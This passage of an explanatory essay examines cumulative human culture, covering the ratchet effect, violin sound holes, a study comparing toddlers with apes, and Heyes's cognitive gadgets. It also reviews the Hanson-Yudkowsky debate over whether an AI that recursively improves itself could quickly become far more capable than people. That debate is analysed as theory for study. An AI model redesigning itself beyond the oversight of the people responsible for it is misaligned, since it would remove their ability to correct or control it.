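# Cumulative culture as an upgrade of human thinking, and as a precedent for self-improving AI

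## What cumulative culture is and what it means to improve the improver

Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge and skill that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Languages, numerals, navigation methods and the sciences grew this way, mostly without genetic change. According to *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023), human skulls stopped expanding roughly 200,000 years ago or earlier, long before anyone could write.

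Anthropologists and psychologists study cumulative culture mainly to explain how humans came to live almost everywhere on earth. It also interests people who think about artificial intelligence, because humans have spent thousands of years making tools for thinking and using them to make better ones, which at least superficially resembles how a machine might redesign itself. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether the resemblance goes any deeper, and the answer depends partly on what counts as an improvement.

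### Social learning and the ratchet

Social learning means acquiring behaviour or information from others by watching, copying or being taught. Many animals do this. For example, meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, use this as an example of a tradition that isn't cumulative, because later meerkats don't improve on it. Mesoudi and Thornton call culture cumulative when an individual changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats, so that improvements accumulate.

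Cumulative culture is usually compared to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. The psychologist Michael Tomasello made the comparison standard. In the ratchet effect, people keep an improvement until someone improves on it again. Real cultures do sometimes lose improvements, however. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of Tasmania, whose people lost complex tools, apparently after changes in the population made the skills harder to preserve.

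The process is simple enough to run in a laboratory. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* (Caldwell, 2018) describes experiments by Caldwell and her colleague Millen in which chains of volunteers folded paper planes or built towers from raw spaghetti and modelling clay. Each volunteer had five minutes to watch their predecessors and five minutes to build. Later volunteers made planes that flew further and towers that stood higher. Everyone had the same materials and time, so the improvement presumably came from having better examples to watch, not from greater ability. None of them made anything that a person working alone could not have made. Caldwell therefore argues that the requirement to exceed what any individual could do should not decide doubtful cases, because it would rule out cumulative culture in its early stages.

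The sound holes of the violin show the same process over about eight centuries. Medieval fiddles had round holes. These became semicircles, then c-shapes that grew longer and thinner, and finally the f-shape of the modern instrument, according to MIT's *Power Efficiency in the Violin*. Nia, Jain and colleagues (2015) explain in *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* why the later shapes produced more power. At the frequency where the air inside the body resonates, the sound depends on air flowing along the edge of the hole, and much of the area inside the edge contributes little. A long, narrow opening therefore gives more power than a circle of the same area. They calculated that the change from circle to f roughly doubled the efficiency. The Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri workshops in Cremona then lengthened the f by about 30 per cent over two centuries, which raised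 the power by roughly 60 per cent.

Nia and his colleagues found these steps small enough to have begun as copying errors, with selection favouring the more powerful instruments. A writer in The Strad, a magazine about string instruments, called that claim spurious, arguing that makers in Cremona had followed strict rules of proportion for the shape and placement of the holes since the early 16th century. The measured trend is an example of cumulative culture either way, because a workshop's rules are also socially learned. The two sides disagree about how much the makers understood, but the instrument improved even though none of the makers could have calculated the airflow.

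### Where cleverness comes from

Henrich and Muthukrishna argue from the history of technology that human brilliance comes from communities sharing information over generations, not from the innate power of individual brains. They call such a community a collective brain. Part of their evidence is that people often invent or discover the same thing independently. More than one person arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating and that no single genius was indispensable. They also cite the many biases that psychologists have found in individual reasoning, which are hard to reconcile with the view that humans are natural problem-solvers.

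Henrich and Muthukrishna claim that the products of cumulative culture in turn make each person "smarter", by which they mean better at solving the problems of their own society and surroundings. People seem to have invented the wheel only once, somewhere in Eurasia. It was hard to think of but easy to grasp from a working example, and people who knew it from carts and pottery later used the same idea in mills, clocks and industrial machines. Fractions and decimals similarly let schoolchildren solve numerical problems that the cleverest members of earlier societies could not have solved, which is why Henrich and Muthukrishna call numeracy a "cognitive upgrade".

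This sense of "smarter" is narrower than the everyday one, and gains in it can come with losses in other abilities. Children in many small-scale societies become good at finding their way by roaming through forest or desert, but they often develop this skill less when they attend school. Multiple invention is also weaker evidence for the claim about origins than it seems, because the inventors of calculus may have been replaceable by one another and still all have had exceptional minds. Mesoudi and Thornton note that some evolutionary psychologists give culture hardly any role and attribute complex behaviour to genetic evolution and clever individuals. To decide between these views, one would want to compare humans with their nearest relatives before culture has had most of its effect on the humans.

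### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, came close to that comparison. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 in African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from reading and school. Each participant spent three to five hours over several days on the tasks, which were new to all of them.

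In the physical half of the design, participants had to track a hidden reward, judge quantities and work out causes. In the social half, they had to learn a solution from a demonstration, use gestures, and follow a gaze or read an intention. The children should have led in both halves if humans simply have more general intelligence, but only in the social half if the human advantage lies in learning from others.

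| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Results on some tasks differed from the averages. Chimpanzees did better than the children at using a stick to fetch a reward (74 per cent against 23), while the children were better at inferring from a noise where a reward lay (85 against 61). All three species did about equally well at pointing to a cup to get what was under it. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* reports that the children did better only at social learning, which oversimplifies the results. Tomasello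 and Moll (2010) add that the correlations between tasks showed no general intelligence factor, and they take the findings as evidence against the idea that humans are apes with more "cerebral horsepower".

That goes somewhat further than the data allow. Participants could score by guessing in 90 per cent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which raises weak performers' scores on the physical tasks and narrows the gaps there. The striking social-learning score is based on only three trials per participant. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the children's lead on some causal tasks could mean that humans specialise in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts. The children were two and a half, while the chimpanzees averaged ten years old, so we can infer little about adults from a tie between them. Still, the study makes it likely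 that, before they start school, humans stand out most clearly in their ability to learn from one another.

### Animal cultures that stop

Researchers disagree about whether animals have cumulative culture. Mesoudi and Thornton accept two studies, both of birds, as meeting their four conditions. In one, a homing pigeon learned a route over twelve flights and then flew it twelve times with a naive partner. The experimenters then kept replacing the more experienced bird with a newcomer. After five generations, the routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown alone or in unchanging pairs. But the improvement has to stop once the birds find the best possible route home.

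Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman built a general argument on such limits in a paper that Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) describes. They argue that accumulation cannot be what sets humans apart, because humpback whale songs grow more complex over time and leafcutter ants have handed down their fungus for millions of years. In their view, human culture is distinctive because it can keep accumulating indefinitely. Morgan suggests that humans can hold long sequences of goals nested inside other goals, and that animals cannot. *The transition from animal to human culture* instead argues that animal traditions spread and persist but in general do not improve. Researchers on both sides still agree about human culture.

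*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2021) distinguishes two ways human culture can keep improving. People can get better at exploiting natural phenomena they already use, as the violin makers did with resonating air, or they can bring new ones into use. Refining the use of familiar phenomena leaves less and less room for improvement, and Derex attributes the unmatched diversity of human culture to the use of new ones.

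Even for humans, the widening may be precarious. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, simulate a society whose culture is one string of 0s and 1s and whose needs and problems are another. The more closely the strings match and the longer they are, the more resources the society has to change either one, but a more complex culture takes more resources to maintain. Most simulated societies exhaust their resources and stall. Open-ended growth is rare and appears only when culture and problems evolve together, with selection strong enough to keep them well matched and enough random disturbance to keep both changing. How rare it is depends on the model's assumptions about maintenance, so the result is better evidence about what open-ended growth requires than about how likely it was in history.

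### Three kinds of gain

A culture can keep accumulating indefinitely without speeding up. People tend to miss this when they talk about cultural progress, because they lump together three kinds of gain that can occur separately.

Cumulative culture can add to what people know. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports that a BaYaka population in Congo has collective knowledge of 32 medicinal plants, though no individual knows them all. Discovering a thirty-third would add to that knowledge without changing how anyone reasons. The longer violin f-hole is the same kind of gain.

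People can also think better by acquiring a cognitive tool, which is a learned procedure, notation or device that lets them solve mental problems faster or solve ones they otherwise couldn't. Someone who has learned fractions can handle a whole class of problems, including ones no teacher showed them.

Finally, a society can get faster at making better thinkers. Improving the improver means improving the source of cognitive tools, so that the next tool arrives sooner or with less effort. A new notation would qualify if mathematicians used it to devise further methods centuries sooner than they otherwise would have, but not if it only made millions of people better at sums. In both cases people would show a large improvement over their ancestors, so we could distinguish the cases only by how quickly later tools appeared.

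### The feedback gain

The feedback gain, written k, is the average size of the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. Suppose someone makes an improvement of size 1. It leads to further improvements of size k, those lead to others of size k × k, and so on. The total is

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

Multiplying both sides by k gives kS = k + k² + k³ + ..., which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − kS = 1, and so

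S = 1/(1 − k).

The formula holds when k is between 0 and 1, because the terms then shrink towards zero. With k = 0.2 the total is 1.25, which is the original improvement plus a quarter as much again. With k = 0.9 it is 10. The total is very sensitive to k when k is close to 1. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to 20, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the total only to about 1.33.

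At k = 1, each round adds as much as the last, so the total grows steadily without limit. When k is above 1, each round adds more than the last. With k = 1.1, the fiftieth round after the original improvement adds more than a hundred times as much as that improvement did. This is the arithmetic behind runaway acceleration, in which growth keeps getting faster because each gain speeds up the next.

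k does not measure how long a round takes. If each round lasted three centuries, a k of 1.1 would look like stagnation to anyone living through it. Culture can also keep improving when k is below 1, because people go on inventing things for reasons unrelated to the loop. If unaided invention supplies one unit of improvement per century and k is 0.5, each unit eventually becomes two, and the culture gains about two units a century for as long as the inventing lasts. Open-ended improvement is therefore not evidence that k has reached 1. Faster growth alone is not evidence either, because a larger population can produce more inventions while k stays the same. Better numerals and better schools also have no common unit of improvement, so historical estimates of k have to be based on how each tool helped people make later ones.

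Language, numerals, writing, schooling, navigation methods and computers are all plausible examples of improving the improver, and the same four questions apply to each. What ability changed, as distinct from what people knew? Is the change in the brain, in a learned procedure or in an outside tool, which a person can lose? Did it make later cognitive tools arrive faster? And what limited its effect, given that none of these changes has yet led to runaway improvement?

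## The dispute over whether writing and science were self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a system uses its gains in ability to redesign itself, which yields further gains. In 2008 Yudkowsky believed that humans had done almost none of this, despite inventing writing and science. Hanson doubted that the line between improving a culture and improving a mind mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the blog posts in which they argued about this and some of their comments on each other's posts. "Foom" was their nickname for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. They discussed human history mainly to judge whether that could happen.

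### The brain as a protected level

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguishes what an improving process produces (the object level) from the structure of the process itself (the meta level). In biology, cats and dinosaurs are on the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is on the meta level. One adaptation often makes others possible, but the cycle usually stays the same. Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which changed the cycle by recombining the genes of two parents.

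Yudkowsky thinks human culture works in much the same way. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but human brains make all of them, and people today have the same brain parts as the first farmers. The brain is therefore a protected level, meaning a part of an improving process that the process's own products don't change. He compares this to someone who jumps from island to island and keeps finding better islands nearby, but whose legs never get stronger. He accepts that writing and science shaped the course of history, and that they reach the meta level to some extent because they change how people think. But he calls their effect on the brain "comparatively shallow".

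One commenter objected that brains aren't constant, since adults grow new brain cells and blind people who read braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the brain's rules for adapting stay constant, not its connections. This makes his claim harder to refute, because someone would have to show that literacy alters how the brain learns. A scan showing only that literacy alters the brain wouldn't be enough, since he expects learning to do that.

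Yudkowsky supports the claim by observing that no training in rational thinking can turn a randomly chosen person into Albert Einstein. He takes this to show that a few genetic quirks outweigh all the self-help books of the 20th century. He adds that nobody would get far by telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment.

Neither observation measures what culture contributes. Self-help books are a poor stand-in for culture, because Einstein and the randomly chosen person both already had language, numerals and schooling. A more informative comparison would be between Einstein and someone with an equally good brain who grew up without any of those. The chimpanzees show that the experimental method is useless without a human brain, but a human brain may also discover little physics without the experimental method. When a result requires both, it makes little sense to ask which contributes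 more. The toddlers' lead over apes in social learning also suggests that much of the human brain's advantage is its ability to absorb culture.

### Five levels of cause

Later in 2008, Yudkowsky divided the causes of any achievement into five levels.

| Level | What it is | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | The mind's basic algorithms | The brain circuits behind vision and memory |
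| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find things out | Science, mathematics |
| Knowledge | Knowledge about the world | How gravity works |
| Object | A particular problem | Building a bridge |

The name of the top level is confusing because psychologists use "metacognition" for thinking about one's own thinking, which would fall under metaknowledge here. Yudkowsky doesn't list writing, but it fits best under metaknowledge too.

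A change on one level affects everything below it. Someone who understands gravity can build many bridges, and people who have science can discover gravity and much else. Humans have worked on the bottom three levels for thousands of years without redesigning the brain's algorithms. An AI might be able to work on all five. Suppose someone gives it the ordinary object-level task of programming a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one in itself and start its next task with a better memory.

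Yudkowsky accepted that culture feeds on itself. He wrote that knowledge had grown with a feedback gain above 1 while brains stayed roughly constant, and that science and professional specialisation had made it grow faster still. But he denied that this loop ran through the brain. He was also less sure about the growth of knowledge than his summary implied. In a postscript he admitted that exponential growth was clearer for material goods than for knowledge, and that he didn't know whether it made sense to say humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of its earlier history.

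### Feeding the output back in

To explain why the missing loop matters, Yudkowsky writes y = f(t) for a process whose output y depends only on the elapsed time t. Someone who owns a bond that pays $10 a year, and who spends the money, has received y = 10t dollars after t years. The annual income stays at $10 because the owner never uses the payments to buy more bonds.

For a process that feeds its output back in, he writes

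dy/dt = f(y),

which means that the rate of growth depends on the level already reached. If the owner puts every payment into more bonds at an interest rate m, then dy/dt = my. Starting from y = 1, the solution is y = e^(mt), which is compound interest.

Technology already seems to grow roughly exponentially with unchanged brains doing the research. Applying the same change to f(t) = e^t gives dy/dt = e^y. Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant, and so

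y = −ln(C − t).

This reaches infinity at the finite time C. Yudkowsky did not think anything would literally become infinite, and he warned that equations like these can't describe a real self-improving AI. He used them to show why a past trend might not continue once the output of research starts to improve the researchers.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite with a k of 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. With a k of 0.9994, it would have levelled off. Fermi had calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining with the 57th layer of the pile,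 although that layer was much like the 56th. Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI was similarly unlikely to land on the narrow boundary between stalling and explosive growth. To progress steadily, at a pace people could follow, it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

A self-improving system can also keep growing without either stalling or exploding. Suppose returns diminish so that dy/dt = √y. Starting from y = 1, the solution is y = (1 + t/2)², which is 36 at t = 10 and 2,601 at t = 100. The system improves forever, but by a smaller percentage per unit of time. The same is true for any other power of y between 0 and 1, so this behaviour doesn't depend on an exact exponent. Only growth by a constant percentage does, because it needs an exponent of exactly 1. Yudkowsky could reply that such growth might still be much too fast for people to follow, since nothing ties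 its time units to human years, but that claim about speed would need separate evidence.

Yudkowsky's evidence against diminishing returns came from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. If selection pressure was constant, better brains can't have become drastically harder to evolve. But Yudkowsky noted that selection on brains may have intensified in the last few million years, and stronger selection could hide diminishing returns.

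### The compiler and EURISKO

Machines had already improved themselves by 2008, and Yudkowsky discussed two that stalled. One was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A programmer can write a compiler in the language it translates and then run it on itself. The result usually runs faster but finds no further improvements, because it still follows the same logic. A second pass therefore produces the same output as the first.

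Yudkowsky noticed an exception. Some compilers might run out of time before they have searched for every possible improvement, and a faster version would find more. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and each gain in speed leads to another a fifth as large. The total gain rises to 24 per cent after the second pass and 24.8 per cent after the third, and can never exceed 25 per cent. The compiler does get better at improving itself, but each gain leads to such a small further gain that the process is almost over after three passes.

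Computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO is a harder case for Yudkowsky. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding good solutions, and could apply them to other heuristics and even to themselves. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat used it to design computer chips and to design fleets for the war game Traveller, in which it became champion without having played a human before. Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than humans or natural selection. But it eventually stopped finding useful changes to itself, even though Lenat helped by weeding out bad heuristics.

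EURISKO had access to its own rules and still stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did for physics. Lenat concluded that it lacked everyday knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a large store of such knowledge entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed Cyc without answering it. The disagreement matters for human history because, if Lenat was right, a culture that accumulates knowledge may supply what a clever self-modifying program lacks.

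### Hanson's timing test

Hanson turned Yudkowsky's theory into a prediction about the past. If changes on the higher levels matter most, growth should have increased most when natural selection and human culture began. It should have increased less with cells and sex in biology, and with writing and science in human history. Other inventions should have mattered even less.

Hanson first compared Yudkowsky's theory with five landmarks in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five were the kind of change Yudkowsky emphasised. Hanson conceded that the fossil record was too poor for a strong test, and put more weight on the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought these three had raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas on Yudkowsky's theory the arrival of humans should have stood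 out.

Hanson also did not think that writing and science had caused the later speed-ups. He said that writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but that few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. In fact, farming began thousands of years before the earliest known writing, which makes it even less likely that writing caused it. Hanson thought people took up farming once they had accumulated enough knowledge about plants and animals to live in one place. He also noted that scientific thinking had appeared at many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that the decisive change for industry was the formation of networks of specialists, which required a large and dense economy.

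Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had read too much into his post, and that he hadn't been thinking about farming when he wrote it. He now explained farming's importance as a cascade in which farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that could support specialists, and he suspected that one person thinking about a topic for a lifetime achieves more than a hundred farmers who occasionally wonder about it. He added that changes to the meta level are rare, so most of the historical record consists of one invention making others possible.

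Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson measured population and resource use rather than how quickly new designs and ideas appear. The two can diverge. If wolves evolve to hunt better but need more food, for instance, the prey may support fewer of them. A better measure in biology would be how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one.

This objection is fair, and it also applies to cognitive tools. A notation could speed up mathematics for centuries before it had any visible effect on harvests, and a test based on timing would miss it. But Yudkowsky had written that after a meta-level change "everything proceeds faster from there", and he offered no other historical measurement to support this. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had no connection with such changes. Yudkowsky never gave a satisfactory answer from history.

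The theory is also hard to test, because almost any history will fit it unless people agree in advance which inventions belong on which level. For example, Yudkowsky counted professional specialisation as metaknowledge, so he could have claimed Hanson's networks of specialists as support for his own view.

### Whether a mind could redesign itself well

Hanson had another objection that didn't depend on dates, which was that a system able to change its own meta level might lack the wisdom to make useful changes. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a weak AI with access to its own code would achieve nothing, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. They disagreed about what happens when the AI is more capable.

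In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, according to an analysis he cited, mainly because of how people had organised themselves on it. Nobody understands in depth why the city works so well. If someone discovered a complete theory of cities, they could in principle design a far better one and make trillions by selling the land. Hanson thought nobody should expect this, because a good city depends on getting many details right. He expected minds to improve gradually too, since their parts also depend on one another in complicated ways.

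Yudkowsky's example of calculus points in the other direction, because a single idea made a huge range of physics problems easier. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether there is a compact theory of intelligence to be found. We can't learn much about this from either comparison, because cities and physics differ on this point and we would need to know more about minds to decide which they resemble.

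### Which changes count as recursive

Hanson also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to mental architecture. Many important inventions let people change things they previously had to accept, and each one creates further opportunities for growth. Hanson had earlier described cycles in which tool A helps people improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. Short cycles with strong effects can produce bursts of progress, but he thought these usually ended quickly. On this view, a machine that rewrites its own code is another example of a familiar kind of improvement.

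Yudkowsky answered that using farming to support more inventors was different enough from directly rewriting one's own code that the two needed different names. He said people had to accept this distinction before they could argue about whether the results would be similar. He suspected that some people applied the term "self-improvement" to humanity because it sounded flattering.

Tim Tyler, who frequently commented on the posts, argued that Yudkowsky should have looked at the combination of person, culture and machine, because that combination is what improves itself. He wrote that people think using the culture they absorb and the machines they add, as well as their brains. The combination can therefore improve even if the brain stays the same, since most of the change happens outside the skull. Tyler pointed out that computers already helped engineers design better computers.

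Yudkowsky answered that many loops are too weak to matter. Someone who buys one bond and spends the interest has used past earnings to raise future earnings, but the effect happens only once. To test whether computing had a strong loop, he imagined engineers at the chip maker Intel having to work with computers from 1998, or receiving sealed computers from 2018. If computers strongly drive their own improvement, progress should be far slower with the old computers and far faster with the new ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the time it took for chips to double in power would change from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen with the old computers, or seventeen with the new ones.

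A commenter who said he had worked at Intel disagreed. He estimated that the time to design a chip would change almost in proportion to the available computing power, because engineers relied heavily on simulations. To be cautious, he assumed that faster computers would not speed up the development of new manufacturing processes, which needed physical experiments. Yudkowsky said he hadn't known how much chip makers depended on simulating chip physics. Tyler added that the experiment left out most of the loop, since Intel's chips also helped people elsewhere write the software and build the other equipment that Intel used.

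One person's recollection can't settle how large the effect is, but it is better evidence than Yudkowsky's guess. The experiment is useful because it avoids the argument over labels. Instead, we ask how much slower people would be at making the next tool if they lost the current one, and we can ask this about numerals or writing as easily as about computers.

### Closed and open investments

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the argument in terms of investment, asking how much cognitive ability a system gains by using what it already has to improve itself. He argued that humans had earned large returns from farming, science and computers but couldn't reinvest them in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms. He expected an AI to grow much faster than humans had because it could reinvest in the equivalents of all three.

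This is clearer than calling the effect of culture shallow, because it specifies which investments people could not make. They could still make others. A society can use its gains to feed more people, teach them for longer or give them better tools, all of which can increase the supply of new ideas without changing the brain's algorithms. To show that the unavailable investments were the important ones, Yudkowsky would have to show that they would have produced larger gains.

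Yudkowsky set out three possibilities. If k is below 1, self-improvement peters out. For example, if a system's returns grow only as the natural logarithm of the work it invests, a million units of work yield about 13.8 units of improvement. Adding those 13.8 units to the original million and investing the total still yields almost exactly 13.8. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up an economy that already grows exponentially. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. If k is well above 1 and each round is short, an AI quickly becomes far more capable than people.

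How fast a chain reaction grows depends heavily on how long each round takes. Fermi's pile doubled its output only every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, k, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Rounds of self-improvement could also differ greatly in length, since a new generation of human scholars takes decades to train, while a program might revise itself in minutes.

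Yudkowsky was more cautious in 2013 than in 2008. He wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve cognitive algorithms, and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

### Chollet and externalised intelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, revived a position close to Tyler's in a 2017 essay called *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in the language, books, tools and institutions of a civilisation, and that someone with an excellent brain who grew up without these would achieve very little. He concluded that civilisation as a whole makes better tools for thinking, and that no individual mind, human or artificial, could set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He considered science an observable example of a self-improving system, and argued that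 it advances at a roughly steady pace despite the growing effort put into it.

Yudkowsky replied the same year, again relying on the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees live on the same planet and some have grown up among people, but they haven't built a civilisation or learned to contribute to ours. He argued that differences between brains can therefore have enormous effects, however much civilisation adds.

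Chollet's claim that a human brain achieves little without civilisation is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that civilisation achieves nothing without human brains. But we can't infer from either claim what would happen if a mind with full access to civilisation also became better at learning from it. Chollet's point about science is more relevant to that question, because it concerns how quickly returns diminish in an existing feedback loop.

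### What is only about words

Hanson noticed that people were using "recursive" to mean either a loop in which each factor encourages the next or growth that accelerates. Culture is clearly recursive in the first sense, since farming helped produce writing and writing helped people manage farms. We then need evidence to tell whether that loop makes growth accelerate. If "recursive" means accelerating growth, we can't call even a program that rewrites itself recursive until we have seen how fast it improves.

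The choice of unit is also partly a matter of definition. Recorded history contains hardly any self-improvement if the unit is the individual brain, but a great deal if it is people together with their books and machines. Tyler and Yudkowsky agreed that human genes had changed little over that time and that computers help people design computers. Hanson granted that, other things being equal, changes nearer the meta level are probably stronger.

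Yudkowsky and Hanson's factual disagreement was about how strong the loops are. Yudkowsky thought the brain's fixed algorithms held progress back more than anything else, while Hanson thought progress depended on accumulating many small improvements across a large society. We have no historical evidence of what people would have gained by redesigning their brains, because nobody has done it, but we do have some evidence about the loop that people did have. Just as we can ask how much old computers would slow Intel's engineers, we can ask how much later astronomy or algebra would have developed if scholars had needed to keep everything in their heads.

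## Language, teaching and imitation as learned ways of learning

Children acquire most of their culture by copying people, talking with them and being taught. If genes supply these abilities ready-made, culture can change what people learn but not how they learn it. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018) argues that children learn to imitate, to understand other minds and even to use language from the people around them, much as they later learn to read. She calls these abilities cognitive gadgets, mental mechanisms that each child builds through social learning and that cultural selection has shaped over generations. She compares the mechanisms to mills and the knowledge they process to grist, and argues that culture supplies both. If she is right, culture has changed human thinking more deeply than Yudkowsky allowed.

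### What the genes supply

Heyes thinks babies inherit a "starter kit" that differs only modestly from a chimpanzee's. Humans are friendlier than other primates, so children can learn from many adults besides their mothers. Newborns also pay special attention to people. They turn their heads for longer to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds. Humans also have stronger versions of general abilities that many animals share, such as working memory, self-control and associative learning, which links events that occur together or actions with their results.

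On this theory, children use these general abilities to build the specialised ones. To test it, Heyes compares what children can do with what their surroundings could have taught them. A skill is probably genetic if it goes beyond anything the child has had a chance to learn, and probably cultural if it varies with the help other people give. It would count against the theory if newborns could imitate, or if infants and apes could understand mistaken beliefs without any conversation about minds. It would also count against it if identical twins were more alike in these skills than fraternal twins, or if children learned them faster in natural conditions than in artificial ones. Heyes looked for evidence of these last two patterns and found none.

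The finding that toddlers beat apes at social learning can't settle whether people learn this ability or are born with it. The toddlers hadn't started school, but they had already spent two and a half years among people who talked to them, played with them and copied their facial expressions.

### Learning to imitate

When people put their hands behind their back, they feel the movement but can't see it. To copy someone else doing this, they have to match what they see to a feeling that is nothing like it. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns could copy facial expressions and hand movements, which suggested that the ability to solve this problem is genetically inherited.

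Later researchers had trouble repeating the result. Janine Oostenbroek and her colleagues followed more than 100 newborns and in 2016 reported no sign that they imitated any of the eleven gestures tested. Meltzoff and others re-examined the data and argued that the babies had copied one gesture, sticking out the tongue. The philosopher Rachael Brown, in *Is cultural evolution always fast?* (2021), treats the dispute as unresolved, citing a meta-analysis of 336 measured effects that didn't settle it. Even if newborns can't imitate, children might not need to learn how, because genes can also produce traits that appear after birth, such as adult teeth.

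Heyes therefore also relies on experiments in which training changes how people imitate. She thinks people learn to imitate by gradually linking the sight of each movement with the feeling of making it. Babies can form these links by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors, playing games in which everyone moves together, and having adults copy them. If so, new experience should be able to create, weaken or reverse the links.

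Training can change people's tendency to imitate. Adults don't usually imitate robots, but after briefly making the same movements as a robot while watching it, they imitated robots as much as they imitated people. In other experiments, a short session of watching one action while performing a different one blocked or reversed participants' automatic tendency to copy. What people learn by watching is also surprisingly specific. After observing a complicated sequence of key presses, they could reproduce it with their fingers in the same positions as the model's, but not with their hands crossed or with their thumbs.

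De Klerk, Lamy-Yang and Southgate found similar evidence in four-month-olds by recording electrical activity in their facial muscles. Babies whose mothers often imitated them were more likely to activate the muscles that matched the expression they saw. This is only a correlation, and responsive babies may encourage their mothers to imitate them.

The training experiments are stronger evidence. They show that experience can alter imitation, but they don't establish that experience created it. Heyes accepts this, and claims only that her theory predicts the results and that they are hard to explain if imitation is inborn.

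### Nicaraguan signers and mistaken beliefs

In psychology, mindreading means working out what people think, want and feel. Heyes compares it to reading print. Both use specialised areas of the brain, and each is associated with a developmental disorder, mindreading with autism and reading print with dyslexia. Since nobody thinks humans evolved genes for reading print, these features can't show that mindreading is innate. Five-year-old identical twins are also no more alike in mindreading than fraternal twins, which suggests that genes contribute little to the differences between children.

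The most striking evidence comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, a special education school in Managua brought together deaf children who had no shared language. They began to create one, and children who joined later developed it further. For *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Pyers and Senghas compared eight signers who had learned the early form of the language, before 1984, with ten who had learned the later form, in 1984 or after. They tested both groups in 2001. All 18 signers had used the language as their main one since the age of six or younger.

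Pyers and Senghas asked the signers to describe what happened in short videos, to see whether they used words for mental states. They also tested whether the signers understood that someone can hold a false belief. As Scientific American describes the test, the signers saw pictures of two boys who put a toy under a bed. One boy left, and the other moved the toy. The signers then chose the picture that completed the story. To choose correctly, they had to realise that the absent boy would still think the toy was under the bed. They could answer by pointing, so the test required little language.

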